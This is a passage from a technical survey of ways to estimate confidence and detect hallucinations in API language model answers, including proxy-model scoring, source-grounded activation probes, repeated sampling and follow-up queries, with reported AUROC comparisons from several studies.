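|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8999 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.8995 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.9492 | 0.63 |

With α at 0.001, the first answer ranks just ahead of the second, and the third stays on top because GPT-4 stated a higher confidence for it. With α at 0.4, the third answer falls to the bottom because of the proxy's low confidence in it. Tie-breaking achieved 86% of the best mixture's gain in AUC for GPT-4, without requiring a customer to tune the weight.

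Sampling GPT-4 five times per question already gave a higher AUROC than the mixture (0.72 against 0.70). Adding Llama to repeated sampling raised AUROC by only 0.02. The proxy's main advantage over sampling was therefore its lower cost.

Some of the proxy's benefit may come from using a probability instead of a stated number, whichever model supplies it. For Llama 2 70B's own answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while token probability had 0.74. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026 when they used Qwen3 32B to judge AI agents' actions. When they asked whether an action was correct, the probability of "YES" had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the model's stated confidence on five of six datasets. Both scores came from the same model, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap.

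### Are the same questions hard for every model?

Shrivastava and colleagues argue that borrowed confidence works because questions that are hard for one model are hard for another. As evidence, they measured the correlation between which questions GPT-4 got right and which questions each Llama 2 model got right. It was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B, the better proxy, and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B.

These correlations are modest. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 was right on roughly 88% of the questions that Llama 2 70B got right and 53% of those it got wrong. For the 13B model, the figures are about 82% and 66%. Even if a customer knew exactly which questions the proxy got wrong, GPT-4 would have answered more than half of them correctly.

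In practice, the customer knows only the proxy's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to whether the proxy itself is right. Llama's confidence predicted whether its own answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.74. For GPT-4's answers, the AUROC was only 0.66, partly because the two models get different questions wrong.

The correlations also don't isolate the effect of question difficulty. When both models choose the same option, the proxy's confidence directly supports the generator's answer, as in teacher-forced scoring. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't report separate results for questions where the models agreed and questions where they disagreed, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from each group.

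Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested shared difficulty more directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used the hidden states of either the target or another model, taken after that model had processed only the question. The main experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

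Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Over all questions, another model's hidden states usually predicted the target model's success about as well as its own did. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found the same with larger models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict success from the question alone, each predicted the other's success about as well as its own.

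Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own hidden states now had a small but fairly consistent advantage. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the best outside probe's AUROC fell from about 0.73 on all questions to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Gemma's own probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53, so correctness on these questions was hard to predict from any source. In mathematics, the target's own hidden states gave no advantage.

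This supports the 2023 explanation but also limits it. Shared difficulty is useful because similar models get mostly the same questions right and wrong. It helps much less where their results differ, and a generator far stronger than its proxy will correctly answer many questions that the proxy can't.

### As generators pull ahead

The 2023 results already contained signs of this problem. The table shows the AUROC of stated and borrowed confidence for four generators, all with Llama 2 70B as the proxy:

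| Generator | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Llama's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 57.1% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Llama answered 58.8% of the questions correctly. Its confidence was most useful for the two generators with similar accuracy and least useful for GPT-4. The stronger generators were also better at stating their own confidence, so borrowing Llama's gave them almost no benefit. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is what we would expect if the same questions are hard for different models.

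Even if AUROC stayed the same, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms with a more accurate generator. Suppose a proxy's low confidence triggers warnings on 400 of 1,000 questions. If the generator gets 200 of those 400 wrong, half of the warnings are justified. If a better generator gets only 40 wrong, a reviewer who checks every warning will find a correct answer nine times in ten.

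In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with recent frontier models. Their seven generators included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They sampled five answers to each question from a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and used the agreement among them as confidence in the generator's answer. This agreement score had an AUROC of 0.466 on 1,376 text-only examples, slightly worse than guessing. Semantic entropy, computed from the same samples, scored 0.467.

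The difference in ability between the models may not be the main reason for this failure. Hayes and colleagues also judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers using its own samples, and the scores were still close to chance on the same hard benchmarks. The sampling methods worked as expected on easier questions with short answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using agreement between another model's samples to judge answers to hard questions, but weaker evidence against borrowing token probabilities, which it didn't test.

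King and colleagues cite the 2023 study as a source for their proxy baseline, but that baseline scored the agent's final action, so its poor results on agent tasks aren't evidence against borrowed confidence either.

### Training a proxy on graded answers

A proxy can be trained to predict which questions the generator tends to get wrong, even if those questions aren't hard for the proxy. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an open-weight model's embeddings, or numerical summaries, of questions to predict whether a stronger generator would answer correctly. With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC reached 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU.

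The size of the open-weight model alone didn't determine how well this worked. The predictions were weaker on SuperGPQA, a benchmark that requires more reasoning. They also transferred poorly between datasets, so a customer would need graded answers from the generator on similar questions.

Like semantic entropy, a score based only on the question can't separate right answers to it from wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by training Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions together with graded free-text answers from eight models, averaging 198 tokens per answer. On Llama 3 70B's answers, the trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). It also slightly outperformed P(True) from Qwen3 32B, a larger model whose answers were not in the training data (0.877 against 0.861).

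Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of the predictor that received less information. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the predictor's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and adding the full response raised it further. The predictor therefore relied only partly on question difficulty.

Hayes and colleagues obtained a similar result with newer generators. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B, which had done worse than guessing as an untrained proxy, on graded answers from their seven generators. It reached an AUROC of 0.863 on new questions, compared with 0.610 for the generators' stated confidence. On 397 questions that only some generators answered correctly, it still tended to rank the correct answers higher, which a score based only on the question can't do.

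Some of that performance depended on labels naming the benchmark and the generator, which raised AUROC from 0.813 to 0.863, but a customer's own questions won't come with a benchmark name. The average AUROC on thirteen generators outside the training data was 0.814. Across eleven of those generators, training on only the four strongest generators gave an average AUROC of 0.649. Adding three weaker ones to the training data raised it to 0.814, probably because they supplied more errors to learn from.

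The trained proxy's probabilities still needed adjustment for new generators. On four open-weight models not used in its training, its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Adjusting the probabilities with 100 graded answers from each model reduced the error to about 0.06.

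## Adding a source document and internal activations to the check

Many API answers are supposed to rest on a document in the prompt, such as a report to summarise or a set of retrieved web pages. This makes the proxy's task easier in one respect. If an answer says when a bridge opened, the proxy only has to compare that date with the one in the document, without having learned it in training. A small open-weight model might therefore be able to check a much stronger generator, because both are given the same document.

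Adding a source document also changes what counts as an error. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, counts a statement in a summary as hallucinated if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. Ordinary surprise is a poor guide to such errors because a proxy model that has learned the fact will assign it a high probability whether or not the document mentions it.

### Surprise with and without the document

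With teacher forcing, a proxy can score the same answer twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The difference in surprise shows how much the document helped the proxy predict the answer. Zhao and colleagues used the same subtraction for tool calls, with the user's request in place of the document.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 but doesn't mention what it is made of.

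| Word in the answer | Relation to the document | Probability with it | Probability without it | Surprise with it | Surprise without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Stated | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| 1930 | Contradicted | 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.61 | 2.53 | −2.08 |
| steel | True but not mentioned | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A check based on ordinary surprise would pass "steel", but the word's near-zero reduction shows that the document did not support it. Words such as "the" also have reductions near zero, so the comparison is useful only for names, dates and other words that carry facts.

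It can also fail when the wrong word appears elsewhere in the document. If the document says that construction paused in 1930, the proxy may assign "1930" a higher probability as the opening date too. Such mix-ups seem to be common. Annotators examined 100 unsupported summary statements for *HALoGEN* and traced 83% of the more capable models' errors to mishandling the source and 17% to outside facts.

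*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) already compared the two probabilities, using a separate language model to measure how likely each word is without the source. The paper's hypothesis is that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that are likely in general, even if they have little to do with the source.

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) compare a model's next-token distribution given the real document with its distribution given a random one. If the two are similar, the model is probably making little use of the document. They combine this with a measure of how late in the network the model's prediction settles, treating later settling as a sign that the model is drawing on memory.

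Yeh and colleagues tested the method on *RAGTruth* (2024), a set of nearly 18,000 model responses in which people marked the unsupported words. The responses answer questions, summarise news or turn structured data into text. When four open-weight models checked their own responses, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for perplexity. Length-normalised entropy, which needs only probabilities, came closer, at 0.70 to 0.77. They also had models check one another's responses, including some from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the model checking a response didn't have to be the one that generated it.

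### A classifier that reads the proxy's activations

In May 2026, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, went further and trained a classifier on a proxy's internal activations. The proxy reads the source, the question and the finished answer in one pass, and the software records 18 kinds of signal. Because it records some of them separately for each part of the network, the classifier receives between 491 and 2,135 numbers per answer. The main signals are:

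- Attention to the source. An attention head is a component that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. This signal measures how much attention each head pays to the document while reading the answer.
- Attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. (It is separate from the entropy of the next-token distribution.) Singh and colleagues expect hallucinated answers to concentrate attention on a few tokens.
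- Perplexity of the answer given the source and question.
- The size of the activations in each layer, including those of the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with memorised facts.
- Early commitment, or how soon the proxy's middle layers settle on a prediction.
- The lowest attention to the source of any token in the answer, which could expose one unsupported word in an otherwise faithful sentence.

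The remaining signals include word overlap with the source, relative length and the output of HHEM-2.1, a separate hallucination detector from the company Vectara.

Singh and colleagues assembled 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets and used 70% of them for training. They also trained a specialist version on the 10,563 training examples from RAGTruth, and it outperformed the general version on RAGTruth with every proxy. The table gives the best RAGTruth result for each proxy. Its last column shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking tasks that they kept out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported statements, so guessing would score 50%.

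| Proxy | AUROC on RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 67.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 68.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 67.8% |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 0.824 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 69.0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.819 | 68.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 69.9% |

The smallest proxy came within 0.012 of the best on RAGTruth, which is useful when the check has to run on every answer. The small gap fits the idea that judging whether a document supports an answer takes less knowledge than answering from memory.

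On LLM-AggreFact, however, every proxy scored 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points below MiniCheck, a dedicated fact-checking model with a balanced accuracy of 75.0%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, because they cut training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Some signals even reversed direction on the longer documents, so values that had suggested an error now suggested a faithful answer. They predict that retraining on longer documents and more data would shrink the gap to 1–3 points, but they haven't shown this.

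The classifier also needs thousands of labelled answers, and one of its inputs, HHEM, is already a hallucination detector. No reported test removes HHEM, so its contribution is unknown. The two attention signals account for over 88% of the input importance in the random forest, one component of the classifier. This is weak evidence that they are more useful than the other inputs, because with Qwen2.5 0.5B they supply 672 of the 743 input numbers, or about 90%.

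The main comparison is with *ReDeEP* (2024), which uses the generator's activations to compare how much it relies on the source and how much on memory. Singh and colleagues report an AUROC 7 to 10 points above ReDeEP's 0.733. But ReDeEP's score depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, it scored 0.73 on answers from Llama 2 7B and 0.81 on those from Llama 2 13B. A comparison on the same answers might show a much smaller lead.

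The results by generator are weaker evidence still, because the processed data didn't record which model had written each answer. Singh and colleagues used artificial groups of 377 answers instead. The two best proxies scored 0.849 on the group attributed to GPT-4 and 0.814 to 0.843 on those attributed to the other five generators, but the 0.849 doesn't measure performance on GPT-4's answers in particular.

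### Results on GPT-4's real answers

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski published better evidence on GPT-4 in *Grounding Probes* (October 2026), using a simpler detector. A proxy model reads the document, question and answer. The detector averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one middle layer, and a logistic regression turns the average into a probability that the answer is unsupported. They matched each RAGTruth response to the model that generated it, then trained the detector on 15,090 responses and tested it on 2,700 others. The table shows the detector's AUROC with Qwen2.5 14B as the proxy, alongside that of LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported words.

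| Generator | Unsupported responses | Hidden-state probe | LettuceDetect | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.904 |

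Across all six generators, the probe scored 0.894, higher than the average of the six separate scores (0.857). The combined score is higher because it also rewards ranking answers from error-prone models above answers from reliable ones. The separate scores are more relevant to a customer who uses only one generator. The GPT-4 score is imprecise because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses were unsupported.

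The probe doesn't seem to need training examples from the generator it checks. Leaving one generator out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, even when none of the test documents had appeared in training. The threshold transfers less well. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 on the two GPT models, which made errors less often.

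Rathmayr and colleagues also ran MiniCheck on their test set, where it scored 0.663. A dedicated fact-checker therefore scored higher than one kind of activation classifier on LLM-AggreFact, but far lower than another on RAGTruth, which supplied that classifier's training labels. How closely the training data matched the task may explain more of these results than the choice between text and activations. The probe's scores fell to between 0.643 and 0.704, depending on the proxy, on summaries from a different dataset, HaluEval.

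*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer generator, using Qwen3 0.6B to check GPT-4.1 mini's answers about financial reports. The classifier caught 94% of the unsupported answers, but 37% of its warnings were false alarms. Its F1 score of 0.75 was close to the 0.77 GPT-5 scored when judging the same answers. Other models produced the labels, so these scores measure agreement with automated judges more than with people.

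### Comparing several answers through their hidden states

Hidden states can also help when there is no document. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, start from the familiar idea that a model's answers vary more when it is unsure. They measure that variation inside a proxy, without labelled training data:

1. Ask the API model the same question ten times.
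2. Feed each answer through the proxy by teacher forcing and keep the hidden state of every answer token from the middle layer.
3. For each pair of answers, find the cheapest way to move one set of hidden states onto the other. This cost is the Wasserstein distance.
4. Turn the table of distances into one score for the question.

If hidden states were single numbers, one answer might have tokens at 0 and 1 and another at 0 and 3. The plan with the smallest mean squared movement leaves the first token in place and moves the second by 2. That mean is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the distance is its square root, 1.41.

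AvgWD is the average distance over all pairs of answers. EigenWD measures how fragmented the answers are, so it is low when they form one tight cluster and high when they scatter. It converts the distances into similarities and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The conversion divides every distance by the median distance, which removes the overall scale. Ten answers with small, evenly spread differences in wording could therefore get the same EigenWD as ten with large, evenly spread differences in fact, although their AvgWD would differ.

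For API models, the paper reports results only for EigenWD. The table compares its AUROC scores with those of two baselines that use only the text of the same ten answers: lexical similarity, which measures shared wording, and discrete semantic entropy. The questions came from SciQ (science), NQ-Open (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

| Generator and questions | EigenWD, Llama 2 7B | EigenWD, Llama 3.1 8B | EigenWD, Qwen3 8B | Lexical similarity | Discrete semantic entropy |
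|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SciQ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, NQ-Open | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-chat, SciQ | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-chat, NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-chat, MATH-500 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

For DeepSeek-chat, EigenWD averaged 0.747 over the three proxies, well above lexical similarity (0.669) and semantic entropy (0.636). For GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.676, barely ahead of lexical similarity at 0.674, and collecting 20 answers widened that lead to only 0.013. With Qwen3 8B as the proxy, EigenWD was worse than lexical similarity on mathematics for both generators, and a customer wouldn't know in advance which proxy to choose.

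Ding and colleagues say that their method significantly outperforms all the baselines on API models. That claim is too strong for GPT-4o-mini, where effective rank, an older score that also uses the proxy's hidden states, averaged 0.678. The mathematics labels are also questionable, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, including its own. Like semantic entropy, the method gives only one score per question.

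### What activations add to probabilities

The clearest comparison of token probabilities and activations comes from work without source documents. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested both on invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama 3.3 70B's own answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.706, while a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.867. The classifier's advantage was less reliable on short trivia answers; with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.918 and entropy scored 0.938. Activations seem to help most with long text, where choices of wording add noise to the probabilities.

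That paper also found that detectors trained on one model's answers worked nearly as well on another's, with AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04. Every detector did better on answers from smaller models, perhaps because larger models' answers contain facts that the detector has no information about. A source document should reduce that problem.

An outside model may even do as well as the generator. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins in Mistral 7B's answers. With the best classifier for each model, the hidden states of the smaller SmolLM2 1.7B gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, while Mistral's own hidden states gave 0.221. The test contained only 57 such tokens and used one random seed, and simpler classifiers favoured Mistral, so the result is only suggestive.

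Activations also contain information that may be missing from a model's stated verdict. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four proxies directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes on the same models. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the direct question used a single untuned prompt.

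None of these papers isolates what activations add to a proxy check that already uses the source document. That would require training two classifiers on the same labelled answers. One would use only the proxy's token probabilities, computed with and without the document, and the other would use those probabilities and the proxy's activations. All six generators in RAGTruth are from 2023, and its longest test inputs are about 2,700 tokens, so it is still unclear how well a small proxy would check a current model's summary of a book-length report.

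## Estimating uncertainty from the API model's text alone

Customers who can't get logprobs can estimate uncertainty from the generator's text instead of using a proxy model. They can send the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or prompt the generator to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Both methods work with any API because they need only text, and they measure the generator's own uncertainty rather than another model's. But they take extra calls, and repeated sampling can't expose an error that the generator makes every time.

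### Three ways to question the generator

The simplest method measures agreement:

1. Keep the original answer and send the same prompt m more times, at a temperature above zero if the API allows it.
2. Compare each new answer with the original.
3. Average the results.

If seven of ten new answers to the bridge question match the original "1932", the agreement is 0.7. Exact matching suits option letters and numbers, but it counts "1932" and "in 1932" as a disagreement. For free-text answers, Bouchard and Chauhan also use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. They run it on each pair of answers in both directions, average the two contradiction probabilities and subtract the average from one. A pair with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 would score 0.15.

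Another method, the discrete variant of semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and uses each group's share as its probability. Ten answers split six, three and one give an entropy of 0.90 nats, as in the earlier example. Dividing this by ln 10, the maximum for ten answers, and subtracting the result from one gives a confidence of 0.61. This number describes the question as a whole, whereas agreement measures confidence in the particular answer the customer received.

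Customers can also ask a model to state its confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan give a model the question and a proposed answer, then prompt it for a number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Either the model that wrote the answer or a different one can do the rating. This takes one short call, but the numbers can be coarse. GPT-4 stated only eight different values in the 2023 experiment with Llama 2.

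*UQLM* (2025) describes a Python toolkit for these methods. Its default score averages exact matching, the NLI comparison and the generator's rating of its own answer.

### How many samples replace a probability

If the generator gives a particular answer with probability p, the share of that answer among n independent samples estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.07. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

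A model whose samples all agree may still give a different answer fairly often. If each sample independently has probability d of differing from the model's usual answer, all n samples match that answer with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. With 20 samples, this probability falls to 5% when d is about 0.14, so 20 identical answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%.

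| Samples | Standard error at a true rate of 0.9 | Chance that every sample gives the 0.9 answer | Highest disagreement rate compatible with identical samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.03 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

Entropy from counts is also too low on average, because a small sample can miss rare meanings. The Good–Turing correction estimates the true number of meanings as K × N/(N − n₁), where N is the number of answers, K is the number of groups and n₁ is the number of groups with only one answer. For the split of six, three and one, the estimate is 3.3. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction based partly on this formula. On GPT-5.4's answers, the correction changed AUROC by less than 0.03 on each of seven datasets. It can't help when all the answers fall into one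 group, because the formula still gives one meaning.

A logprob has no such limit, since one answer is enough to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.9999. This mattered in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, where Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nearly identical answers in all its samples on two multiple-choice sets, and the agreement and entropy scores had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.56. On one of those sets, AI2-ARC, the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.93.

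More samples help when the answers vary. For GPT-4o on CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54–0.57 with one extra sample to 0.75–0.80 with fifteen, though the gains shrank as the number of samples grew. Each sample costs about as much as the original answer, including any hidden reasoning. The customer can send the calls in parallel to limit the added delay, but comparing the answers also takes time. Grouping ten answers can require checking 45 pairs, each in both directions.

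### What the samples estimate

The share of samples that agree depends on the temperature. If a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.70 and "1930" a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16. Customers of GPT-6.2 and Claude 5 Sonnet can't choose the temperature, so their samples estimate probabilities under whatever setting the provider uses. These estimates may still be good enough to rank answers, but a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

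The best temperature varies by task, so being unable to adjust it is a drawback. For the detectors that Pawar and colleagues trained on both tokens and meanings, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, but increased it from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA.

Some software also uses top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for OpenHalDet. If "1932" were a single token with a probability of 0.92, their software would select it every time, so all the samples would agree no matter how many they drew.

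When a model's reasoning is hidden, repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that the logprobs of the visible answer miss. Those logprobs can indicate near-certainty even when the reasoning leads to different answers in different runs. If it arrives at 1932 in seven runs out of ten and at 1930 in the other three, repeated sampling will show both answers.

This may explain a difference between model families in the results of *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). The paper compared scores on four API models that still returned logprobs, drawing ten samples per question. The table shows the AUROC of the best score of each kind, averaged over five sets of short-answer questions.

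| Generator | Best token-probability score | Best text-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.661 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.743 | 0.731 |

The Gemini models can reason before they answer, and the GPT-4o models don't. The gap was widest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities scored 0.542 and the best text-only method scored 0.845. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test whether reasoning was the cause, and the two model families differ in other ways. Still, losing access to a reasoning model's logprobs may matter less than customers think.

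### Agreement, judges and token probabilities

Bouchard and Chauhan's study, finalized in November 2025, compared agreement scores, token probabilities and judges. They asked four models 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and drew 15 extra answers per question at temperature 1. Among the individual scores, an agreement score had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, a judge in 8 and a token probability in 5.

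That count understates how well token probabilities performed, because GPT-3.5 returned none in this setup. Scores based on them could be tested in only 18 combinations, and only two such scores were included. The judges' performance varied widely. GPT-4o was the best of the three in 19 combinations, while GPT-3.5 was only slightly better than guessing on grade-school arithmetic. Models tended to judge answers better on datasets where their own answers were more accurate, which gives customers a practical way to choose a judge.

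OpenHalDet, from June 2026, covers a wider range of tasks, but its generators are all open-weight and mostly small, and it drew only five samples per question. On Llama 3.2 3B, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.580, while three ways of comparing samples scored 0.679 to 0.693. Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, matched the best of the three on question answering, at 0.712. On code, similarity of wording across samples scored 0.719, while perplexity scored 0.544. Repeated generation always took more computation, and it seems easiest to justify for code and mathematics.

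Combining several scores usually helps if the customer has graded answers. Chauhan and colleagues trained classifiers on the scores and found that simple ones often stopped improving at 100 to 200 graded answers. Classifiers that used only text-only scores beat the best single text-only score in 19 of 20 cases. The researchers call them nearly as effective as classifiers that also use token probabilities, which somewhat overstates their performance. Across the five short-answer sets, the text-only classifiers averaged 0.787 and the full ones 0.819. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one mathematics set, the figures were 0.785 and 0.902.

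### When every sample has the same meaning

In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues studied how often grouping by meaning fails and whether token probabilities can help when it does. On most datasets, they sampled ten answers per question from each of three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, and from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. When all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero. This happened for 39% of the questions with hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and for 99% on summaries of invented financial texts, with the other datasets in between.

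Their TopK score adds the mean token entropy over all the sampled answers to the variance of the answers' mean logprobs. Neither depends on how the answers are grouped. A second detector, Stacked, is a logistic regression trained on token and meaning features together. The table shows AUROC on GPT-5.4. "Graded similarity" measures how far the answers spread, using only their text and without sorting them into groups.

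| Dataset | Entropy from counts | Graded similarity | TopK | Stacked (spectral version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
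| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

Part of the failure comes from the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, so two answers that differ by one digit can easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries and cheques, graded similarity scored far higher on the same samples, so those answers must have differed in ways that the grouping missed. Customers without logprobs can fix that by comparing the decisive names and numbers directly. On SQuAD and the finance and law questions, graded similarity was barely better than guessing, and the token probabilities added information missing from the text.

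Token probabilities also failed when the generator was confidently wrong. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the questions with a hallucinated answer and a single meaning group had a lower TopK score than the median question without a hallucination.

Across all four models, a version of Stacked had the best or tied-best AUROC in 11 of 26 model-dataset combinations and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. The datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, so most of the close rankings are uncertain. GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's logprob, which reduced TopK to the variance between answers. GPT-6.2 returns no logprobs, so its customers can use only the text half of the method.

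### Predicting errors from follow-up questions

A generator's replies to questions about its answer can also help predict whether that answer is right. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, call their method QueRE:

1. Get an answer from the generator.
2. Ask about 50 yes-or-no questions about it, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?"
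3. Record the probability of "yes" for each.
4. Train a linear classifier on these probabilities, using answers already graded as right or wrong.

The replies don't have to be truthful, as long as they differ between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, QueRE had an AUROC of 0.775 for GPT-3.5 and 0.732 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.750 and 0.555 for semantic entropy. On programming problems, QueRE scored 0.680 and 0.792 for the same two models. Agreement between samples scored only 0.50 to 0.52 in all four cases, but the best text-only scores in Chauhan and colleagues' study ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on mathematics. QueRE's lead over sampling may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

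QueRE uses logprobs, but a customer can estimate each probability by asking the follow-up question several times. In a test with GPT-3.5, replacing the probabilities with samples lowered AUROC by less than two points. Sam and colleagues simulated those samples from logprobs that the API had returned. A customer without logprobs would have to pay for the calls, and ten replies to each of 50 questions would mean 500 calls per answer. They also show that the sampling error in the classifier grows with √n/k, where n is the number of graded answers and k is the number of replies per question, so a larger training set requires more replies per question.

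The classifier transferred fairly well between question sets. For Llama 3 70B, training on SQuAD and testing on Natural Questions gave an AUROC of 0.896, and the reverse gave 0.793. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) also trained a logistic regression on features from repeated queries. They found that a classifier built for one model worked on others for the same dataset, which could reduce the grading needed when the generator changes.

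### Compared with a proxy

The table compares these methods with teacher-forced scoring by a proxy model that runs on the customer's own machines. All of them need some graded answers to set a threshold.

| Method | Extra API calls per answer | Delay | Who receives the text | Graded answers for training | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or entropy from counts | Usually 5 to 20 | About one more answer if the calls run in parallel, plus comparisons | The API provider again | None | Errors that vary between runs |
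| Stated confidence | One | One short reply | The API provider again, or the judge's provider | None | Errors that the generator or judge rates as doubtful |
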